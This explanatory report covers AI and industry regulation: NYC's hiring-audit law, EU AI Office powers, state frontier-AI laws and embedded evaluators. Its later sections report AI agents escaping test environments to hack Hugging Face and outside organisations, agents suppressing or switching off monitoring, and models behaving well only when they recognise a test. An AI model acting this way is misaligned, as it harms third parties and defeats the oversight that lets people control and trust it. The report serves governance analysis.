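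*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) provides the most direct test. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised the Environmental Protection Agency to look for and report their own violations. Plants were more likely to keep this promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment, or if they already had a poor record. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

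### Conditions that separate the two groups

The difference is partly in what the firm stands to lose. A plant that finds a way to use less solvent may save money, so a required plan can pay for itself. Facebook would have lost business by punishing its most valuable developers, and Boeing wanted to avoid the cost of extra pilot training. Planning helps most with problems a firm would want to fix if it noticed them. When a rule works against the firm's interests, someone outside the firm has to enforce the plan.

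It is also harder to pass off a document as performance when results can be counted. The plants Bennear studied had to report how many pounds of chemicals they released, and the public could see the figures. Krieger and colleagues cite similar evidence from employment, where agreements that held employers to targets for hiring or promoting women and minorities raised the numbers of both in management, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. PwC's assessments had no comparable number, such as the share of rule-breaking apps that Facebook had removed.

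A plan's value also depends on who writes it and what legal protection it gives. The Nimrod's safety case was written without the crews and engineers, who were most likely to notice a leaking fuel joint. A document loses much of its value if it serves as legal protection. An employer has to find out whether its policy works if it expects a judge to test it, but has little reason to if showing the policy is enough to win in court.

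Anthropic gained little from leaving its contractor platforms unfiltered. A rule requiring it to map every route to its models might well have exposed the gap, even with light supervision. By contrast, delaying the release of a profitable model over an ambiguous test result would cost the company money, and outsiders could not easily measure the benefit. On this evidence, a required safety plan is much less likely to affect the decision whether to delay, unless someone outside the company can test the model and has the power to stop its release.

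## What happened when New York City required audits of AI hiring tools?

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its Local Law 144 applies to employers who use automated tools to screen job applicants or employees being considered for promotion. The New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, later examined the city's first two years of enforcement, making this the first AI audit law whose enforcement has been measured.

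### What employers have to do

The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the city twice postponed it while officials wrote the detailed rules. *Local Law 144 of 2021* and its rules (City of New York, 2021) allow an employer to use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city about the planned use and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

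The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, as does a failure to give notice.

For a tool that picks candidates, the audit is simple arithmetic. The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selected, then divides it by the share for the most successful group. The result is the impact ratio. The auditor calculates it by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these. The city's rules include an example, part of which looks like this:

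| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |

Federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer whose tool scores 0.5 to publish the result and keep using the tool. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that, according to city guidance, employers don't have to act on the results. In theory, applicants would avoid employers with biased tools, which would give employers a reason to buy fairer ones.

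### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the city's rules define this narrowly. A tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A company that weighs a tool's score equally with an interview therefore needs no audit, but a company that uses the same software and gives the score slightly more weight does.

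Employers make this judgement themselves. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that a hiring manager might give the software the most weight even if the company calls it one factor among several, and that it isn't clear how anyone would find out. Industry lobbying helped shape the definition, according to earlier research that Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues summarise in *Auditing the Audits* (2025).

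### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers from Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports, measured compliance about five months after the law took effect. The researchers took a random sample from a list of employers that included recent recruiters of Cornell graduates and highly ranked internship providers. Acting as job-seekers, 155 students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its listings on LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers checked the findings and asked the employers to correct any errors.

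Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 with vacancies in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice, according to Consumer Reports. On either count, about 5% of employers had an audit that a determined applicant could find.

The other 95% had not necessarily broken the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided its tool fell outside the definition. It might have been waiting for an auditor, sent its notices by email, or posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look. It might have run an audit and not published it, or never have heard of the law. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases like this, where outsiders can count the employers who comply but can't tell which of the others are breaking the law.

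The students found 13 different audit reports with 386 impact ratios, 96% of them above 0.8. But employers had good reason to withhold bad results, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. The researchers thought some lawyers might be advising employers that ignoring the law was safer than publishing evidence against themselves.

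### What the published audits leave out

In a 2025 study presented at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit posted under the law. After hundreds of hours, they had 116 audits in 44 reports, dating from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, though more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use applicant-tracking software, which often includes some automated processing. The city keeps no public register. Some employers and auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the researchers had to save their own copies.

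Many of the audits also lacked data on applicants' race or sex, and small gaps can change the result. In the city's example, the tool assessed another 250 people whose sex or race was unknown, and the auditor left them out of the ratios. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, including them would lower the ratio for Black applicants from 0.84 to just under 0.8, which fails the four-fifths rule. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often conceal such a violation in the real audits.

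They also criticised the required measures for not matching how employers use the tools. If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above it, the impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, all 20 could be men.

In earlier research that Gerchick and colleagues summarise, auditors described trouble getting the data they needed and worried that loose rules would let bad actors pick flattering numbers. Most employers lease their tools from vendors, who hold much of this data but have no duties under the law. The rules bar an auditor from holding a job with the employer or vendor, or a financial stake in either, but the employer still hires the auditor, much as the polluting plants in Gujarat hired theirs before the experiment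 there.

### The state checks the city

The closest thing to a back-check was a review by the Comptroller's auditors of enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. In December 2025 they judged the system run by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency responsible for the law, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

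DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received hardly any. A technology vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports two in two years. To see why, the auditors called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints. According to the blog post, only three of the 12 calls went to the right place, which fits DLA Piper's figure of 75% misrouted. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by the consultants Timko and Schmidt, reports that an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Most of the test calls were never recorded as complaints about hiring tools.

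A better helpline would probably have brought in only some of the missing complaints, because applicants who never receive a notice may not know that software rejected them, let alone how much weight the employer gave the software's score.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies for compliance and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way employers posted the results. If all 17 were real breaches and included the one DCWP found, DCWP's detection probability was about 6%. In the inspection game, even constant checks of that quality deter a company only if its loss from getting caught is at least 16 times its gain from the breach. The detection probability could be higher, since no court has tested whether the 17 were breaches.

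DCWP had written an "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews but didn't use it, and it didn't consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation when deciding whether companies had broken the law. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that DCWP, in testimony on a separate City Council bill, said it was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence" and described its approach to Local Law 144 as "education-first".

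The choice of companies also limited the review. DCWP took all 32 from lists of employers with published audits, which researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The review therefore could not have caught an employer that used a covered tool without any audit. The state auditors looked for such employers in federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints, which DCWP had not routinely used as leads.

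Sources disagree about how much the agency could do without a complaint. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the agency no proactive powers to investigate. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller's auditors considered proactive enforcement allowed but rarely used. The law lets the city go to court to correct any violation, and its enforcement clause doesn't require a complaint first.

### The city's response

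The auditors made 13 recommendations. DCWP accepted ten in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, track annual audits, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, and it wouldn't commit to investigating all the potential violations the auditors had found. The agency cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is weak reassurance, because the agency had barely looked for such evidence and turned down the proposals most likely to produce it.

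New leadership has since made DCWP much more aggressive. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over in early 2026. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), the mayor plans to add 71 positions to the agency's staff of 450. In September, Levine announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. The same month, the agency reached a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash under the city's delivery worker laws. According to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026), DCWP and two other city agencies declared in October that a company can't escape responsibility for breaking the law by blaming an algorithm.

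WilmerHale lists Local Law 144 among the laws DCWP enforces but describes no penalty under it in 2026. The law firm was warning its clients about the agency, so it would probably have mentioned a large fine, though it could have missed a small one. In May a council member proposed an AI oversight office inside DCWP, with its own complaint portal, according to Hoodline (2026). City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) separately orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

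### Absent enforcement and paper compliance together

Employers who posted nothing mostly faced no enforcement. They could interpret the law's definitions so that it didn't cover them, and the agency rarely looked for employers who had done this wrongly. The regime therefore failed at the first two of the six stages from rule to changed conduct. Some of these employers may be breaking the law and others may have no duties under it, but no public record shows which are which.

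Paper compliance describes the 32 reviewed companies better. An official reviewed their published audits and found almost nothing wrong, but a more careful reader found many possible faults in the same material. To catch those faults, DCWP needs reviewers who follow the workbook and can judge whether an auditor used suitable data.

Some of the paper compliance results from how Local Law 144 is written. An employer can comply by accurately reporting that its tool is badly biased and continuing to use it. Publicity could still lead employers to change their conduct, but trained students struggled to find the audits. Applicants who ask for a human review also have no general right to one. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination.

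The law did change some employers' behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some avoided the tools altogether, even without enforcement. It is unclear whether their applicants benefited, because human recruiters can also be biased and no law requires employers to publish an audit of them.

### From employers to AI developers

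New York's experience is only a partial guide to supervising the companies that build advanced AI. The city has a huge number of employers and no list of those using covered tools, whereas a regulator would quickly notice if one of the few frontier developers failed to publish a required document. A threshold set in computing operations also leaves less room for argument than a rule that depends on how much weight a manager gives a tool's score. New York's auditors often had to work with whatever a vendor supplied, but an auditor admitted to a developer could examine the model and its logs directly.

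In other respects, hiring tools should have been easier to audit than AI developers. Auditors could count how many people a tool selected from each group and report the results in a small table. There is no similar calculation for claims about catastrophic risk, so a reviewer with little technical help would probably miss even more. Complaints would also be less useful for finding violations, because the public has no way of knowing that a developer skipped a safety test.

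## How are governments supervising frontier developers?

The European Union's AI Act puts the makers of general-purpose models (models that can do many different tasks) under the direct supervision of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from frontier developers, and access to their models, without waiting for a complaint. A Commission department called the AI Office does this work.

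The developers' own duties began a year earlier. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every maker of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Makers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, as its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains.

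Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that the AI Office can use in turn:

1. It can request documents and information, such as technical documentation and the developer's reports on its models.
2. It can evaluate a model if the documents aren't enough, or if its panel of scientific advisers warns of a serious risk. It can appoint outside experts for this and demand access to the source code, or to the model through an API, the interface that other software uses to send a model requests.
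3. It can order the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Before ordering measures, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph warns that if these talks produce only vague assurances, developers will conclude that the office doesn't want a confrontation.

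The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would exceed €9 billion. Sources disagree about the fine for ignoring a request for information. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million, while Mondaq says the full 3% applies. Both ceilings would be far above California's limit of $1 million per violation.

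The power to enter a company's premises is narrower. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can inspect premises and interview staff when it investigates certain AI systems, including those built by the same company as the underlying model. An inspector could therefore visit a developer's offices to examine a chatbot, but to examine the model itself, the AI Office has to rely on documents and whatever access it gets to the model and its code.

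### A voluntary code as evidence of compliance

Most large developers use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they are obeying the EU AI Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies another way. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta didn't sign at all.

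In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories more trust, while other companies can expect more requests for information and have to answer in more detail. This is a little like Harrington's scheme of a lightly watched group and a strictly watched one, except that companies enter the lightly watched group by signing a document rather than by passing an inspection. If officials took the signature as proof of good conduct, they would make the same mistake as the American judges who accepted an employer's policy without asking whether it worked.

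Supervision of frontier developers doesn't seem to have degraded into paper compliance so far. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and both have since received formal requests for information.

The Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where these talks are not enough. It told companies that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", because the talks would continue and might intensify.

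### How many people do the work

Published staff numbers for the AI Office vary, partly because some count the whole office and others only the people who supervise advanced models. In July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff in six teams, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. Overall, the office appears to have about 145 staff, roughly 40 of whom work on safety.

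The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for 2027, subject to the EU budget. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, not counting other staff. The safety and compliance teams now have 72 people in total, so they would have to more than double.

Pay is only one of the obstacles to hiring at the EU AI Office. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in autumn 2025 that advertised salaries ran from $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures. The office can hire only EU citizens, faces pressure to balance nationalities and takes months to make an offer. At the time, it had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, though it has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as adviser.

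The office can also draw on the Scientific Panel, whose 60 independent experts advise it on risks and on how to evaluate models. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Miles Brundage, lead author of the audit proposals in *Frontier AI Auditing*, as a member. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss models that had escaped their developers' control. But the experts have other jobs and can't replace full-time inspectors.

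### The first requests for information

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. He is a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, so he probably saw some of the requests. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on the 26th in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mondaq's date may come from Virkkunen's announcement on LinkedIn that weekend.

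The European Commission requested information from more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission would not name them. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, independent outside evaluations and how they monitor a model's use after release. It sent a second set of questions to companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had stayed out of the informal talks, asking for the missing summaries and an account of how the companies complied with EU copyright law.

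The companies probably had to answer, though this isn't entirely clear. Mätzler notes that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request when the AI Office investigates an AI system, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. For general-purpose models, however, Mondaq describes fines for ignoring a request, and Virkkunen had told Parliament that requests would become mandatory in August.

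The questions were sensible. Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A developer can answer that with a policy document, but officials can also ask for test results and incident logs, which are harder to produce just to satisfy them.

### Two break-ins and a disputed exemption

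That question arose because in July an AI agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. Constantin, citing the same report, writes that both had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. An official who only wanted a complete file could more easily have accepted what the companies had offered.

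The investigations may fail on a legal point. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, which is when these break-ins happened. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, also say the rules don't apply to the testing phase. A Commission spokesman disagrees in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, saying the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

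The duty to notify the Commission of a model still in development suggests that the Act was meant to apply before release. One of OpenAI's two models was already on the market, so an exemption for unreleased models may not cover the whole incident. But the Commission would still have to show an effect on the EU market. If the lawyers are right, the regime fails at the first of the six stages from rule to changed conduct, because the rule doesn't cover the conduct that went wrong.

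### What three American states let officials check

The United States has no comparable federal law, so three states have written their own. All three require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but they differ in what officials learn and whether anyone outside the company must check it.

California's SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has already opened registration for large developers, who will have 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

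| Law | In force from | What officials can see | Required outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published frameworks, incident reports within 15 days | None |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Registrations, published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Much the same | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
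| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | August 2026 | Documents on request, access to models and source code | None, but the AI Office can order an evaluation |

Under SB 53, California officials can check that a framework exists and covers the required topics. They need an incident report, a whistleblower or an investigation by the attorney general to find out whether the developer follows it. New York's shorter deadline gets information to officials sooner but doesn't help them verify it.

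What developers must report also depends on how the law defines an incident. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, provided the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the Hugging Face hack met that definition, so a developer could plausibly claim that it didn't have to report one of the most serious known failures of AI containment to the state.

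Of the three states, Illinois comes closest to requiring someone to check whether a developer follows its framework. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that Illinois's audits will be much more useful if the developer can't choose a lenient auditor and if someone else repeats part of the auditor's work. Until 2028, Illinois officials will mostly depend on the companies' own accounts, as officials in the other two states do.

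### California sues OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has gone further than any other official in response to the Hugging Face hack. He opened a formal investigation in August. In late September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court.

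The suit rests on two older areas of law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. He says the company failed to secure and monitor its tests of increasingly powerful models, and that the Hugging Face attack was only one of 80 known incidents. The Unfair Competition Law bans illegal as well as deceptive business practices, so breaches of other laws can support a claim under it. But press accounts of the suit don't mention SB 53, the state's new AI law, and the state's main case doesn't seem to depend on it.

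Bonta already had a binding agreement with OpenAI, signed when he cleared its restructuring in 2025, that required the company to make security commitments. One was an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The committee evidently didn't prevent the hack, but that alone doesn't show whether it reviewed the tests carefully, badly or not at all.

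The complaint also alleges that OpenAI withheld the full range of incidents it knew about during the investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint as saying that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, OpenAI treated a legal demand for evidence as a public relations task. But Bonta sued only about seven weeks after the late September subpoena, and large companies often take longer than that to hand over documents.

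OpenAI disputes this account. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a spokesman says the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He says OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

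The fines Bonta is seeking would hardly deter OpenAI. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he wants $2,500 per violation. That would total $200,000 if each of the 80 incidents counted once, although a court could count violations differently. Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure test environments, and give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. That order would matter much more, because it would change OpenAI's conduct directly and the company would risk further penalties if it disobeyed.

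The suit also shows how much a state without inspectors depends on what a company chooses to disclose. Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. He also cites a later paper in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer.

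### Federal demands and testing by consent

Federal officials have mostly asked questions too. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which had overseen Facebook's privacy assessments, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, which lets it examine whether a company kept its promises but doesn't specify what safety measures the company must take.

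Government testing institutes examine the models directly. The largest, Britain's AI Security Institute, had about 250 staff in August 2025, some 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. It began with £100 million, more than double the EU AI Office's €46.5 million, and can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical posts. But when Transformer compared the two bodies, Britain had no equivalent of the EU's AI Act for the institute to enforce. The institute's American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, began testing models under voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024.

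Government institutes that test AI models can find dangers that wouldn't show up in a developer's documents, and developers that let them in benefit from their expertise. But a developer that expects a bad result can delay access, offer an older model or limit the tests. An institute without legal powers can do little about this except complain publicly, and it might then lose access to the next model.

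Britain has the testers but lacks the EU's legal power to demand a test. That power may not be enough when a developer is abroad, because a fine can put pressure on the company but can't make another government lift an export restriction. The New Indian Express reports that the EU took months to test Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model, after the US government issued export control orders. An anonymous EU official admitted that this could happen again.

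In September the European Commission said it was building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this. The AI Office could use these environments to check a developer's tests and look for weaknesses the developer hadn't considered.

### Can a small office do more than collect documents?

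The AI Office is arguably large enough. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement, so they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. If the 38 people in the safety team divided their time evenly among six developers, each developer would have about six officials watching it, whereas the United States has one safety inspector for every 7,300 workplaces.

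The office's conduct so far partly supports this view. It used its powers within three weeks. It targeted its questions, sending safety questions to the most advanced developers and copyright questions to companies that had stayed away from its informal talks. Most importantly, it reportedly rejected OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents as insufficient. The New Indian Express adds that, according to the Commission, the rules have already forced developers to hand over information, but the Commission's spokesman declined to give details, so outsiders can't judge what it learned.

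The other possibility is that the office will never do more than request documents. By early December it had not announced any compulsory model evaluations, corrective orders or fines against model developers. Four months is too short to conclude much from that. Christoph points out that when the Commission began enforcing its rules for large online platforms in 2023, it opened formal proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year.

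Politics may hold the office back for longer than staff shortages do. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google in July under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. The anonymous official conceded that the EU might think twice before using its full powers against American AI firms, because Europe depends on their technology. The admission is more believable because the official had good reason to deny it. In the inspection game, even a fine of 3% of turnover deters companies little if they doubt that the Commission would impose it.

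California has shown that officials dissatisfied with a company's documents can do more than ask for further documents. But Bonta went to court, where a case can take years, and only after a public disaster. He has no staff who routinely examine developers before something goes wrong.

For now, the EU's record fits the more pessimistic view better, because every known formal step has been a request for information. The first evaluation that a developer can't refuse would be good evidence against that view. But the office would run that test in its own facilities, and the summer's break-ins came from weak containment and monitoring inside the companies. Checking those requires examining the developer's own test environments.

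## Do evaluators inside AI companies see enough?

Outside evaluators have begun to work inside the companies where the summer's break-ins started. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff had much the same access as its own employees, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four research groups. Embedded evaluators, as the industry calls them, spend weeks or months at a company and see internal models, code and records that it normally keeps private.

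Until recently, outside evaluators often got only a finished model shortly before its release. As Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face hack, which arose much earlier in development. Companies use models in-house long before releasing them. The risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. In addition, a model may behave well only because it recognises a test. Apollo is itself an outside evaluator and would benefit from wider access, but Anthropic's contractor lapse supports its argument, because no test of a finished model would have revealed it.

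### Six days at OpenAI

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR stated that they had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

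Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had a more difficult job when they went to OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face hack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in total after two more invitations. Together, the three had at most 18 working days there.

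The evaluators had far more material than they could read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers and were much less reliable. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

A person can check the records that an agent flags, but won't see the ones it wrongly ignores. One remedy is to read a random sample of the ignored records. If researchers read 300 of them and find nothing important, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the ignored records matter. But 1% of a million records is still 10,000, and one of those could explain how a hack began.

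METR and Redwood also each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring of AI agents between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used company devices that never left the building.

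The two researchers found several new weaknesses in about three weeks, which is the best evidence so far that a very small team can find real faults if it has inside access. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The public got a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received, and the researchers couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

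### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's October paper, *An update on independent evaluators*, sorts evaluators into three tiers, with METR's six staff at the top. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the reports. Evaluators in the lower tiers get less access and more limited rights to publish.

Employee-like access lets evaluators look for themselves, which is a large improvement on the review of Anthropic's February risk report. For that review, METR worked from documents and written answers, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

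But what evaluators choose to examine also matters, because access alone isn't enough. Anthropic's own employees had access too, and the contractor lapse still lasted eleven months.

Six people can't check everything at a company the size of Anthropic, but they may not need to. Suppose they can examine a tenth of its safety work in a year. If they choose that tenth at random and keep the choice secret, every piece of work has a 10% chance of being inspected. If they agree the scope with the company beforehand, the other 90% has no chance of being inspected. So the freedom to choose what to examine may matter more than a few extra staff, especially if the company could move its riskier work out of scope.

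### OpenAI's four agreements

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Anthropic's plans by promising outside evaluators "employee-like access" too. On 16 November, the day California sued it over the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI announced its first agreements, which are narrower than Altman's promise.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, on agreed models, periods and questions |
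| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training that rewards a model for good results | One training run; the scope of a second assessment, on monitoring, was still under discussion |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks; no publishing about models that OpenAI uses only in-house |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

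Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions for the six Apollo staff: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. If all six work full-time, they will have roughly 500 working days between them, compared with at most 18 for the team that investigated the hack.

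To answer these questions, Apollo can examine relevant code, training data and training records, and can question intermediate versions of a model. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but agreed not to withhold information merely because it was unfavourable.

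Transluce has access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released. It can also read selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and OpenAI's safety cases. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

### Who may talk to the evaluators

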